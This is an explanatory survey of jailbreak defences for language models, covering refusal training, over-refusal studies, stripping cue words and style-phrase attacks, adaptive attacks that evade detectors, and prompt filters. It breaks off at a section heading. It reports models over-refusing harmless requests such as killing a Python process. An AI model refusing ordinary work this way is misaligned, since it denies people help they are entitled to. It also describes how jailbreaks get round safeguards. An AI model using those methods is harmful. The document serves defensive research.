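# Refusal-based jailbreak defences and the alternatives that work on a model's hidden states and word probabilities

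## How refusals, jailbreaks and jailbreak tests work

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text one word or piece of a word at a time. The text these models learn from includes material on poisons, malware and fraud, so developers train them to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The usual protection is a refusal-based defence, in which the model or a separate filter has to recognise a forbidden request and decline it. Other defences work on the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

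### From a request to an answer

A programmer whose Python program has frozen might ask a model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it, so the list for "process" comes to reflect that the question is about software. These lists are the model's hidden states, which researchers also call activations or representations.

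The model uses the hidden state at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If "Sorry" has a logit of 4 and "Sure" a logit of 2, then "Sorry" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "Sure". The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try because of the random draw.

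A defence can act at several points along this path.

| Where it acts | What it does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Blocks or rewrites the prompt, or adds safety instructions | The text |
| In training | Changes the weights, the stored numbers that fix how the model computes | The weights |
| In the hidden states | Reads them for signs of a jailbreak, or shifts them | The hidden states |
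| In the logits | Raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens | The logits |
| On the output | Blocks or revises the answer | The text |

Surveys classify defences slightly differently. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six, and both have a single class for everything that happens inside the model while it runs. The table splits that class. A representation-level defence reads, shifts or retrains hidden states. It may use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, or steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states or removes one. Some steering methods rely on a refusal direction, along which the hidden states of refused prompts differ from those of answered ones. A logit-level defence changes the scores or probabilities of possible next tokens without changing the hidden states.

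### How developers train refusal, and why it fails

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* that overly cautious examples lead a model to refuse harmless requests, while permissive ones weaken its safety. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the first model's answers, and the first model learns to produce answers that score highly.

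All of this training makes the wanted reply more probable for the kinds of request in the data, but it doesn't give the model a definition of harm. Any feature that separates the dangerous requests from the harmless ones will lower the training error, whether it is the danger itself or a word that dangerous requests tend to contain.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the best-known account of why such training fails, naming two causes. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict within the training itself, because developers want the model to follow instructions and write fluently as well as stay safe. In the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, the training objective penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained version while it learns to refuse. If a prompt favours helpfulness strongly enough, the model can comply despite its safety training.

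Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and encodings than pretraining does. A model may therefore understand a request whose form resembles nothing it learned to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in one common text encoding, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and it answered them with fewer safeguards. Wei and colleagues inferred that scale alone would not fix the problem, since safety training would have to cover each new ability.

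Wei and colleagues' tests fitted this account. They tried about thirty methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and at least one method worked on each model for every request in their main set. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks succeeded. The researchers could not inspect how either model was trained, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that a model resists individually but not when they are combined.

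### Rigid heuristics

Neither cause determines what a model has learned to respond to instead of harm. It may have learned a rigid heuristic, a rule tied to a surface feature that accompanied harm in the training data but is not itself harmful. For example, a model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" will correctly refuse "How do I kill a person?" but will also refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" It might also help a would-be murderer who uses a different word.

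Refusing the murderer is not evidence of such a rule, because a model that recognised harm would refuse too. The evidence has to come from the model refusing harmless requests that contain the word, or answering harmful requests that lack it. It is stronger when the requests are compared in pairs that differ in little else, and when the pattern holds over many pairs, since any model will occasionally give a strange refusal.

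Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built pairs of this kind, including the one about the Python process, and tested the largest chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2 on them. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%, so a good part of the caution came from the prompt rather than the weights. Röttger and colleagues attributed the remaining refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases.

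Some of the replies suggest that a model can understand a harmless question and still object to it. When asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote anything harmful but then listed ways to pass the time, so it had evidently worked out the innocent meaning. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless questions. Most of those asked for private details of fictional characters, so the refusals seem to follow a rule about the topic more than one about a particular word.

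### What the tests measure

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If a judge (a person or a program) marks each of N requests with c_i = 1 for a harmful answer and c_i = 0 otherwise, the rate is (1/N) Σ c_i. A model can score zero by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They mostly do this with pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

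Three collections of test prompts recur in this field. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for scoring attacks on them. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful counterparts. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 pseudo-harmful prompts, which a model produced by rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones. It also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, and 600 harmful prompts as a check.

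Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. One would expect this if most developers had made their models safer by making them warier in general, rather than by teaching them to recognise harm better. The hard subset exaggerates over-refusal because Cui and colleagues filled it with prompts that several leading models had refused. XSTest, by contrast, is now too easy for a good score to prove much, since Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of its harmless questions properly by 2024.

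Detectors, which flag a prompt as a jailbreak or let it pass, need two further measures. The true positive rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. What matters to an attacker is a prompt that both works on the model and slips past the detector. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compute this evasion rate as

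evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − true positive rate).

Suppose a tester has 500 jailbreak prompts and 500 harmless ones. Without a detector, 400 of the jailbreak prompts obtain a harmful answer, an attack success rate of 0.80. The detector flags 475 of the 500 jailbreak prompts, a true positive rate of 0.95, and 25 of the harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.05. The evasion rate is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 20 prompts in 500. (The multiplication assumes that the detector misses working and failed jailbreaks equally often. If all 25 prompts it missed were working ones, the true figure would be 0.05.)

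When jailbreaks are rare, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% can raise mostly false alarms. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, a million requests contain 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of jailbreaks would flag 950 of these, along with 49,950 harmless requests, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. The measured false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the tester chose, because a detector that seldom flags ordinary questions may still flag a request for a bomb-shaped cake.

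Attack success rates need even more care, because they depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks on three open models in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was, the success rate was 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also looked at 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it. Keyword matching plainly failed there, but nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels either.

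The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each without a jailbreak, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The length at which the tester cuts off an answer can also shift the rate by up to 30%, according to Mazeika and colleagues.

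Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A defence with a 5% attack success rate in one paper may be no stronger than a defence with a 40% rate in another if the papers used different judges or a different number of tries.

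### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The choice of attacks can mislead more than any of this. A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks against a defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, requires the attacker to start after the defence is complete and to use knowledge of how it works. Static and adaptive attacks can give very different results. When Zhang and colleagues adapted an attack to one detector that reads hidden states, 81% of the prompts jailbroke Llama 2 and 78% both jailbroke it and evaded the detector, so the detector caught only about 4% of the successful prompts.

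Attackers also differ in how much they can see, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and hidden states and can calculate how any change to the input would alter the hidden states. With black-box access to logits, the attacker can send prompts and see the scores of possible next tokens. With the least access, the attacker sees only the text the model returns. These levels don't describe what the attacker knows about the defence, and an attacker may know exactly how a filter works without having a copy of the model behind it.

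Security researchers nevertheless assume that the attacker knows the defence, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. He held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that nobody can count on keeping a method secret, and that a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less, but not the other way round. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

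Carlini and colleagues also argue that random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Known attacks are a poor substitute for an attacker's search because their makers tuned them to older defences. A new defence may stop them even though a small change would let them succeed. Resisting known attacks is therefore, in their view, necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

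In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences for image classifiers, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% for most.

Testing with full white-box access may overstate the danger to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, since they count an attack as a break only if it stays within the conditions for which the designers claimed security. A white-box success against a closed model is a warning about the defence, but it does not prove that a customer could repeat the attack. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, every user has white-box access and can decide whether to run any filter around the model.

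## Refusal training that learns wording instead of harm

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process is reacting to the word "kill", but the refusal doesn't show where that reaction came from. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders can't check what the model learned from. Researchers can instead train a model on a known set of refusals, change one thing about the set and see which harmless requests the model then declines. Two groups did this with open models in 2026, one by changing the requests in the training data and the other by changing the answers.

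### Training requests with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that much of a harmful request is harmless text. One of their examples begins "Explain the steps" and asks how to force open a locked filing cabinet in an office and take confidential documents. The opening words and the mentions of an office, a filing cabinet and documents are harmless on their own, but refusal training pairs the whole sentence with a refusal. Any of these parts could become what they call a refusal trigger, a cue that remains after the harmful part of a training request is removed.

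To isolate the triggers, Xue and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. The filing-cabinet example became a question about how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then reworded the remaining rewrites at three distances from the original. The most distant version of the example asks how to obtain documents safely from an office and doesn't mention a cabinet.

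They trained an "uncensored" copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which hardly refused anything beforehand. The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = α × error on refusals + (1 − α) × error on harmless answers.

With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. With α = 0.2, it also learns from ordinary harmless instructions taken from Alpaca, a general collection. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

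| Harmless test requests | Before safety training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requests with the harm removed | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, different words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Most distant rewording | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. The last column is stronger evidence, because that model was also trained on many helpful answers and still refused most of the harmless remainders. It refused less often as the requests became less similar to the training data, which would be unexpected if it were equally likely to refuse any request.

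Triggers can't account for all of the refusals, so a general tendency to refuse also played a part. After training with the ordinary harmless data, the same model refused 95.75% of the grade-school maths problems in a standard test, and these problems have almost nothing in common with a burglary.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers in the hidden states of a small Llama 2 model that they had trained on refusals. They gave it a set of general questions and took the hidden state at the last token of each, from the fifteenth layer onward. They then compared these hidden states with those of the triggers by cosine similarity,

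cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each question they averaged the similarity over the layers and over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers. The questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

This fits their account but doesn't show which is the cause and which is the effect. The hidden state at the last token also reflects what the model is about to write. If the model was about to refuse both the question and the trigger, their hidden states might be alike for that reason alone.

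The repair that Xue and colleagues tried gives better evidence. If the harmless remainders cause the unnecessary refusals, teaching the model to answer them should reduce those refusals. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. Refusals of maths problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%, and refusals of general questions fell from 57.22% to 21.11%. When they built the harmless data from the more distant rewordings instead, the model refused 54.56% to 60.34% of the general questions. A close match to the harmful requests therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data.

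The repair was incomplete. In Xue and colleagues' results, this model still refused more prompts than before safety training on all five harmless test sets, although they write that the repair brought refusals below their original level. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the model refused 16.83% of prompts before safety training, 99.85% after training with ordinary data, and 59.21% after training with matched data.

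It also made the model somewhat less safe. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests, the attack success rate rose from 1.36% with ordinary data to 7.95% with matched data. With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on written answers, the rate rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. A model that had learned to distinguish harm from its surroundings would not have lost safety this way, so some of the improvement probably came from the model becoming more willing to answer in general.

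All of these figures depend on keyword matching, which itself checks only wording, and Xue and colleagues list this as a limitation. Keyword matching may detect refusals fairly well here, since the model had just learned to refuse in stock phrases. It is less reliable for measuring the loss of safety, because a useless answer can count as a successful attack.

### Training answers without the refusal

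In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the answers but kept the requests the same. Most refusals in safety data combine a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason, such as the danger to other people. In a sample of 256 answers from a widely used safety dataset, 222 opened with a refusal and then explained it.

Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests from this dataset and had a large Llama model rewrite the answers in several ways. Some versions kept both parts and others kept only one. They also varied how specific the reason was to the request. For a request about making counterfeit money, a specific reason is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained models that had only been pretrained, so that no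 earlier safety training could interfere.

The results below are the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of plainly harmful requests.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest questions | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
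| Reason only | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Generic reason only | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Request-specific reason only | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both the stock sentence and the reasons apologised and talked about preventing harm. The model trained on the reasons alone explained how to inflate one, but still warned against blowing up a house. Both models had seen the same harmful requests and reasons, so the difference came from the stock sentence.

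A likely explanation is that the same sentence follows every harmful request, so the model can predict it from any sign of harm, such as an alarming word. Reasons differ from one request to the next, so predicting them takes some grasp of what the user wants to do. This would also explain why the request-specific reasons worked best.

Several further tests support this reading. Reasons are longer than stock statements, so Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, about the length of a statement. Compliance with the harmless questions was 0.74, so length was not the cause. They then put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. Compliance dropped to 0.44, almost as low as with an apology, although the phrase is not a refusal. Replacing the single stock statement with fifteen different ones raised compliance from 0.39 to 0.55, so much of the damage seems to come from repetition.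 Compliance was also higher, at 0.60, when the statement came at the end of the answer instead of the beginning, which fits other evidence that the opening words of an answer have an unusually large influence.

In another test, Kim and Kim tried to tie refusals to a chosen word by adding the stock statement only to answers whose requests contained that word and leaving the other answers as reasons alone. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while compliance with questions containing "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. Each word had only 50 test questions, and some effects were tiny. When the word was "kill", compliance with questions containing it fell from 0.82 to 0.76, a difference of three questions, although the drop was larger in a Mistral model, from 0.86 to 0.70. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with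 those questions fell whichever word the statement was tied to.

They also blanked out the words of a question one at a time and measured how much each affected the model's uncertainty about its first token. They judged by hand whether the influential words in 79 harmless questions were relevant to the meaning. The model that had learned from both parts relied on a risky word in 48 cases and on relevant words in 7. The model that had learned from reasons alone relied on a risky word in 0 cases and on relevant words in 78.

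The size of the main effect is less certain, because Kim and Kim's judge, another language model, counted any answer to a harmless question as a refusal if it contained an apology or a disclaimer, even if the answer also helped. One such answer expressed regret that an AI has no body to shoot a goal in football, then gave tips on shooting. Models trained on apologies will give more answers like this. Human raters agreed well with the judge on 550 answers, but these all came from a model trained on reasons alone. Some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.71 may therefore reflect needless apologies rather than withheld help.

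The problem also appears in larger models. Xue and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Kim and Kim's four main models have between 7 and 9 billion, but Kim and Kim repeated their experiment with a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a 72-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Dropping the statement raised compliance with the harmless questions from 0.50 to 0.75 in the Llama model and from 0.42 to 0.79 in the Qwen model. More data of the same kind didn't help. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 0.16 of the harmless questions after learning from statements alone, and with 0.70 after learning from reasons alone.

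A stronger objection comes from the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained and released. It complied with 85% of the harmless XSTest questions, more than any of the experimental versions, and with only 7% and 4% of the requests in the two harmful collections. Meta doesn't disclose enough about its training data to show how it did this, and XSTest is an old and fairly easy test. Even so, the result suggests that a large developer can avoid much of the over-refusal seen in these experiments. The experiments show only what a few hundred stock refusals teach a model with no other safety training, so they don't establish that deployed models refuse mainly because of wording.

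### Harmful requests without the expected cues

A model that relies on wording should also make the opposite error and answer harmful requests that lack the usual warning signs. Standard tests may miss this, because their harmful requests are full of such signs. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain many phrases like "without getting caught", which few real wrongdoers would use when trying to get past a safeguard. The requests are also repetitive, and by one measure of similarity, more than 45% of the 520 in AdvBench are nearly identical to another.

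Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, then tested ten models on versions of the requests that kept the harmful aim but not the cues. They had access only to the models' text. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate was 3.86% with the cues and 87.54% without them. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% with the cues and 79.10% without them. The models that became unsafe included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the weakness is not confined to small open models.

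The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cue words, because the new versions also differed from the originals in other ways. AdvBench dates from 2023 and is public, so developers may have trained their models on its requests or similar ones, which could partly explain the low starting figures.

Ordinary changes of wording can have a milder effect. *Prompt Injection Evaluations (2026)* reports more than 3,200 runs in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received prompts they had refused, slightly reworded without changing the meaning. Both models refused over 94% of the time, yet about a third of the prompts had at least one version that wasn't refused. Chance could explain this even if the wording made no difference, because a model that failed at random in 5% of tries would fail at least once within eight tries on about a third of prompts.

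Asking for an answer in a particular style, such as a list, can also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Phrases that ask for a style are common in harmless requests and have no bearing on whether a request is harmful. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared 2,134 harmful requests from seven test collections with versions reduced to their harmful core. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the style phrase was present. The size of this effect was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

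One weakness of the comparison is that a request stripped to its core may be only a noun phrase, which a model might answer with a harmless definition because the user's intent is unclear. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Xiao and colleagues found the same trend in a separate test, in which they added the style phrases themselves.

Their training experiment gives more direct evidence of the cause. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for lists or all asked for poems, with answers that contained nothing about safety. The attack success rate rose most for harmful requests in the style used in fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned to treat that style as a sign of safety because it accompanied harmless requests in the training data, and attackers can exploit this rigid heuristic.

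As in Xue and colleagues' experiment, matched data undid much of the damage. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 poem-style instructions raised the attack success rate on poem-style requests by 39 percentage points. Adding 50 ordinary safety examples cut the rise to 17 points. Adding 50 safety examples that also asked for poems left the rate slightly below its level before fine-tuning.

### Whether better training solves the problem

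These repairs support the reply that a model learns wording because its data is poorly chosen, and that better data or better training would teach it to recognise harm. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models (2026)* gives some direct evidence from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. When the researchers enlarged their safety data from 500 to 3,000 examples, over-refusal almost disappeared, with little effect on other abilities. They suggest that the larger set showed the model a wider range of harmful and harmless requests. Kim and Kim found that more stock refusals made matters worse, so variety is probably more important than quantity.

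Training on harmful requests paired with correct refusals is not enough, because a model can score perfectly on them without learning what harm is. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked this while training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the model's refusals came to depend heavily on the formatting around a request. Over the next 60 steps that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on alarming words. After about 100 steps the model was earning almost the maximum reward, so further training could correct little, even though the model was still refusing harmless requests.

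*Discern Truth from Falsehood (2026)* describes a related effect in fine-tuning on written refusals. Partway through training, a small Qwen model had about a 10% chance of refusing a normal prompt. A training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for others that the model processes similarly. By the end, the tested models refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

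Liu and colleagues tried to teach models to judge a request by its harm instead of its wording. They hid the words of a harmful request one at a time to find which most influenced the refusal, then had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing those words. The model lost reward if it refused the harmless request. Together with a step that weakened the link between refusal and formatting, this reduced over-refusal by more than 58%. They tested models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

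#### Reasoning about the request

Another way to improve training is to teach the model to think about a request before deciding how to respond. OpenAI did this for its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment. The developers give a reasoning model a request, the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it. They record its reasoning and answer, discard the unsafe answers and train the new model on the rest without showing it the policy. The new model learns to recall the policy and apply it. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit.

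This should make a model less dependent on single words, but an example from OpenAI researchers shows that it doesn't always. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise and the other was blunter. In its reasoning, o3 treated the first as a calculation, and it answered in full. Its reasoning on the second brought up the weapons policy, and it refused. The wording appears to have affected whether the model's reasoning covered safety at all.

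Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that such reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models with 1.7 billion to 20 billion weights. The reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the prompt, and when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too. But a quick refusal is a good response to a harmful prompt, so the test is better evidence of how the models reason than of whether they misjudge ambiguous requests.

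As a remedy, Kim and Kumar give the model two rewards during training on harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and another for giving a safe final answer. They expect a model that has worked out what a harmful reading would involve to be better at judging whether the user means it. A model with 1.5 billion weights that they trained this way had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they compared. A developer would presumably have to hide the reasoning from users, since it would contain some harmful material.

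#### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues question whether a model should sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones at all. Many questions in biology or computer security are dual-use, meaning that a student and an attacker might ask them in the same words, so a model cannot distinguish the two from the request alone. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, therefore rewards the model according to what its answer contains. The model may answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer.

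During reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer's safety s and helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would get 0.6. The model therefore gains by finding the most helpful answer that is still safe. Because a stock apology gets so little reward, the model has less incentive to refuse just because a prompt contains an alarming word.

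OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, using two models that differed only in which training they had received. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

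GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the method's effect. GPT-5's failures were less serious as well. Among unsafe answers to prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

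*ALTSTEER (2026)* describes a growing body of later work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method steers the model to reply more constructively while still refusing harmful requests.

Safe-completion training makes a request's wording matter less, but wording still affects whether the model refuses. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse if the user states a harmful purpose, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. The model also has to recognise which details would be dangerous, and it learns this from graded examples, just as earlier models learned to recognise forbidden requests. Yuan and colleagues' test prompts came from everyday ChatGPT use, so the results don't show how well the model makes this judgement when an attacker adapts to it.

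## Filters that flag a prompt before the model answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still use separate software to check each prompt before it reaches the model. Such a filter needs only the text, so it also works with another company's closed model. When a new attack appears, the developer can update the filter without changing the model. But a filter can depend on wording just as heavily as a refusal-trained model does.

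### Keyword lists

The simplest filters look for particular words and phrases. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, which searches the prompt for known attack phrases and suspicious patterns and adds up a threat score. If the score passes a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt or removes the suspicious part.

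Checking a prompt against a list of phrases takes almost no time, but the list is a rigid, hand-written heuristic, and the developer has to extend it whenever attackers change their wording.

### Perplexity checks

Some automated attacks add a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. No list could contain every such string, but they are all improbable as text, and a language model can measure this as perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens,

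log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 10, the prompt's perplexity is 10.

A long prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose 90 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10 and another 10 each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, but that of the 10 unlikely tokens is 10,000. A windowed filter therefore checks short stretches of the prompt separately.

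*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on five small open models. At most 1% of the gibberish attacks got through. The basic filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that discards prompts, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

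The researchers also adapted the attack with white-box access. The most successful version jailbroke the models in 52% of cases and passed the windowed filter in 32%. Making the text more fluent weakened the attack, so the researchers thought the filter might keep working until attackers had better tools.

Later attacks needed less gibberish. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. Harmless inputs also varied so much that any threshold would have produced many errors. When Google tested Gemini against instructions hidden in emails, the filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A better threshold wouldn't solve this, because a harmful request in plain English is no less probable than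 a harmless one.

### Altered copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing a tenth of the characters in a gibberish string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Its defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each and runs the model on all of them. A judge program marks each answer as harmful or not, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority.

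If each altered copy has a probability α of getting a safe answer, the probability that the vote comes out safe is

P = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, P is about 99.4% when α = 0.8 but only about 15% when α = 0.3. Voting makes the more likely result for a single altered copy even more likely, so it helps against attacks that a few typing errors would ruin but can weaken the defence against attacks that survive them.

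With more than six copies, the success rate of the gibberish attack fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against a readable attack, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

Robey and colleagues found that an attack adapted to the defence did no better than the original. This is weak reassurance, because Tramèr and colleagues broke image defences whose designers had also run adaptive tests.

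The defence needs no access to the model's weights, but ten copies require ten runs. It also makes answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes changing the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning.

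The judge can also misclassify replies. When Robey and colleagues changed many characters in the prompt, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several common judges count such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

### Reminders added to the prompt

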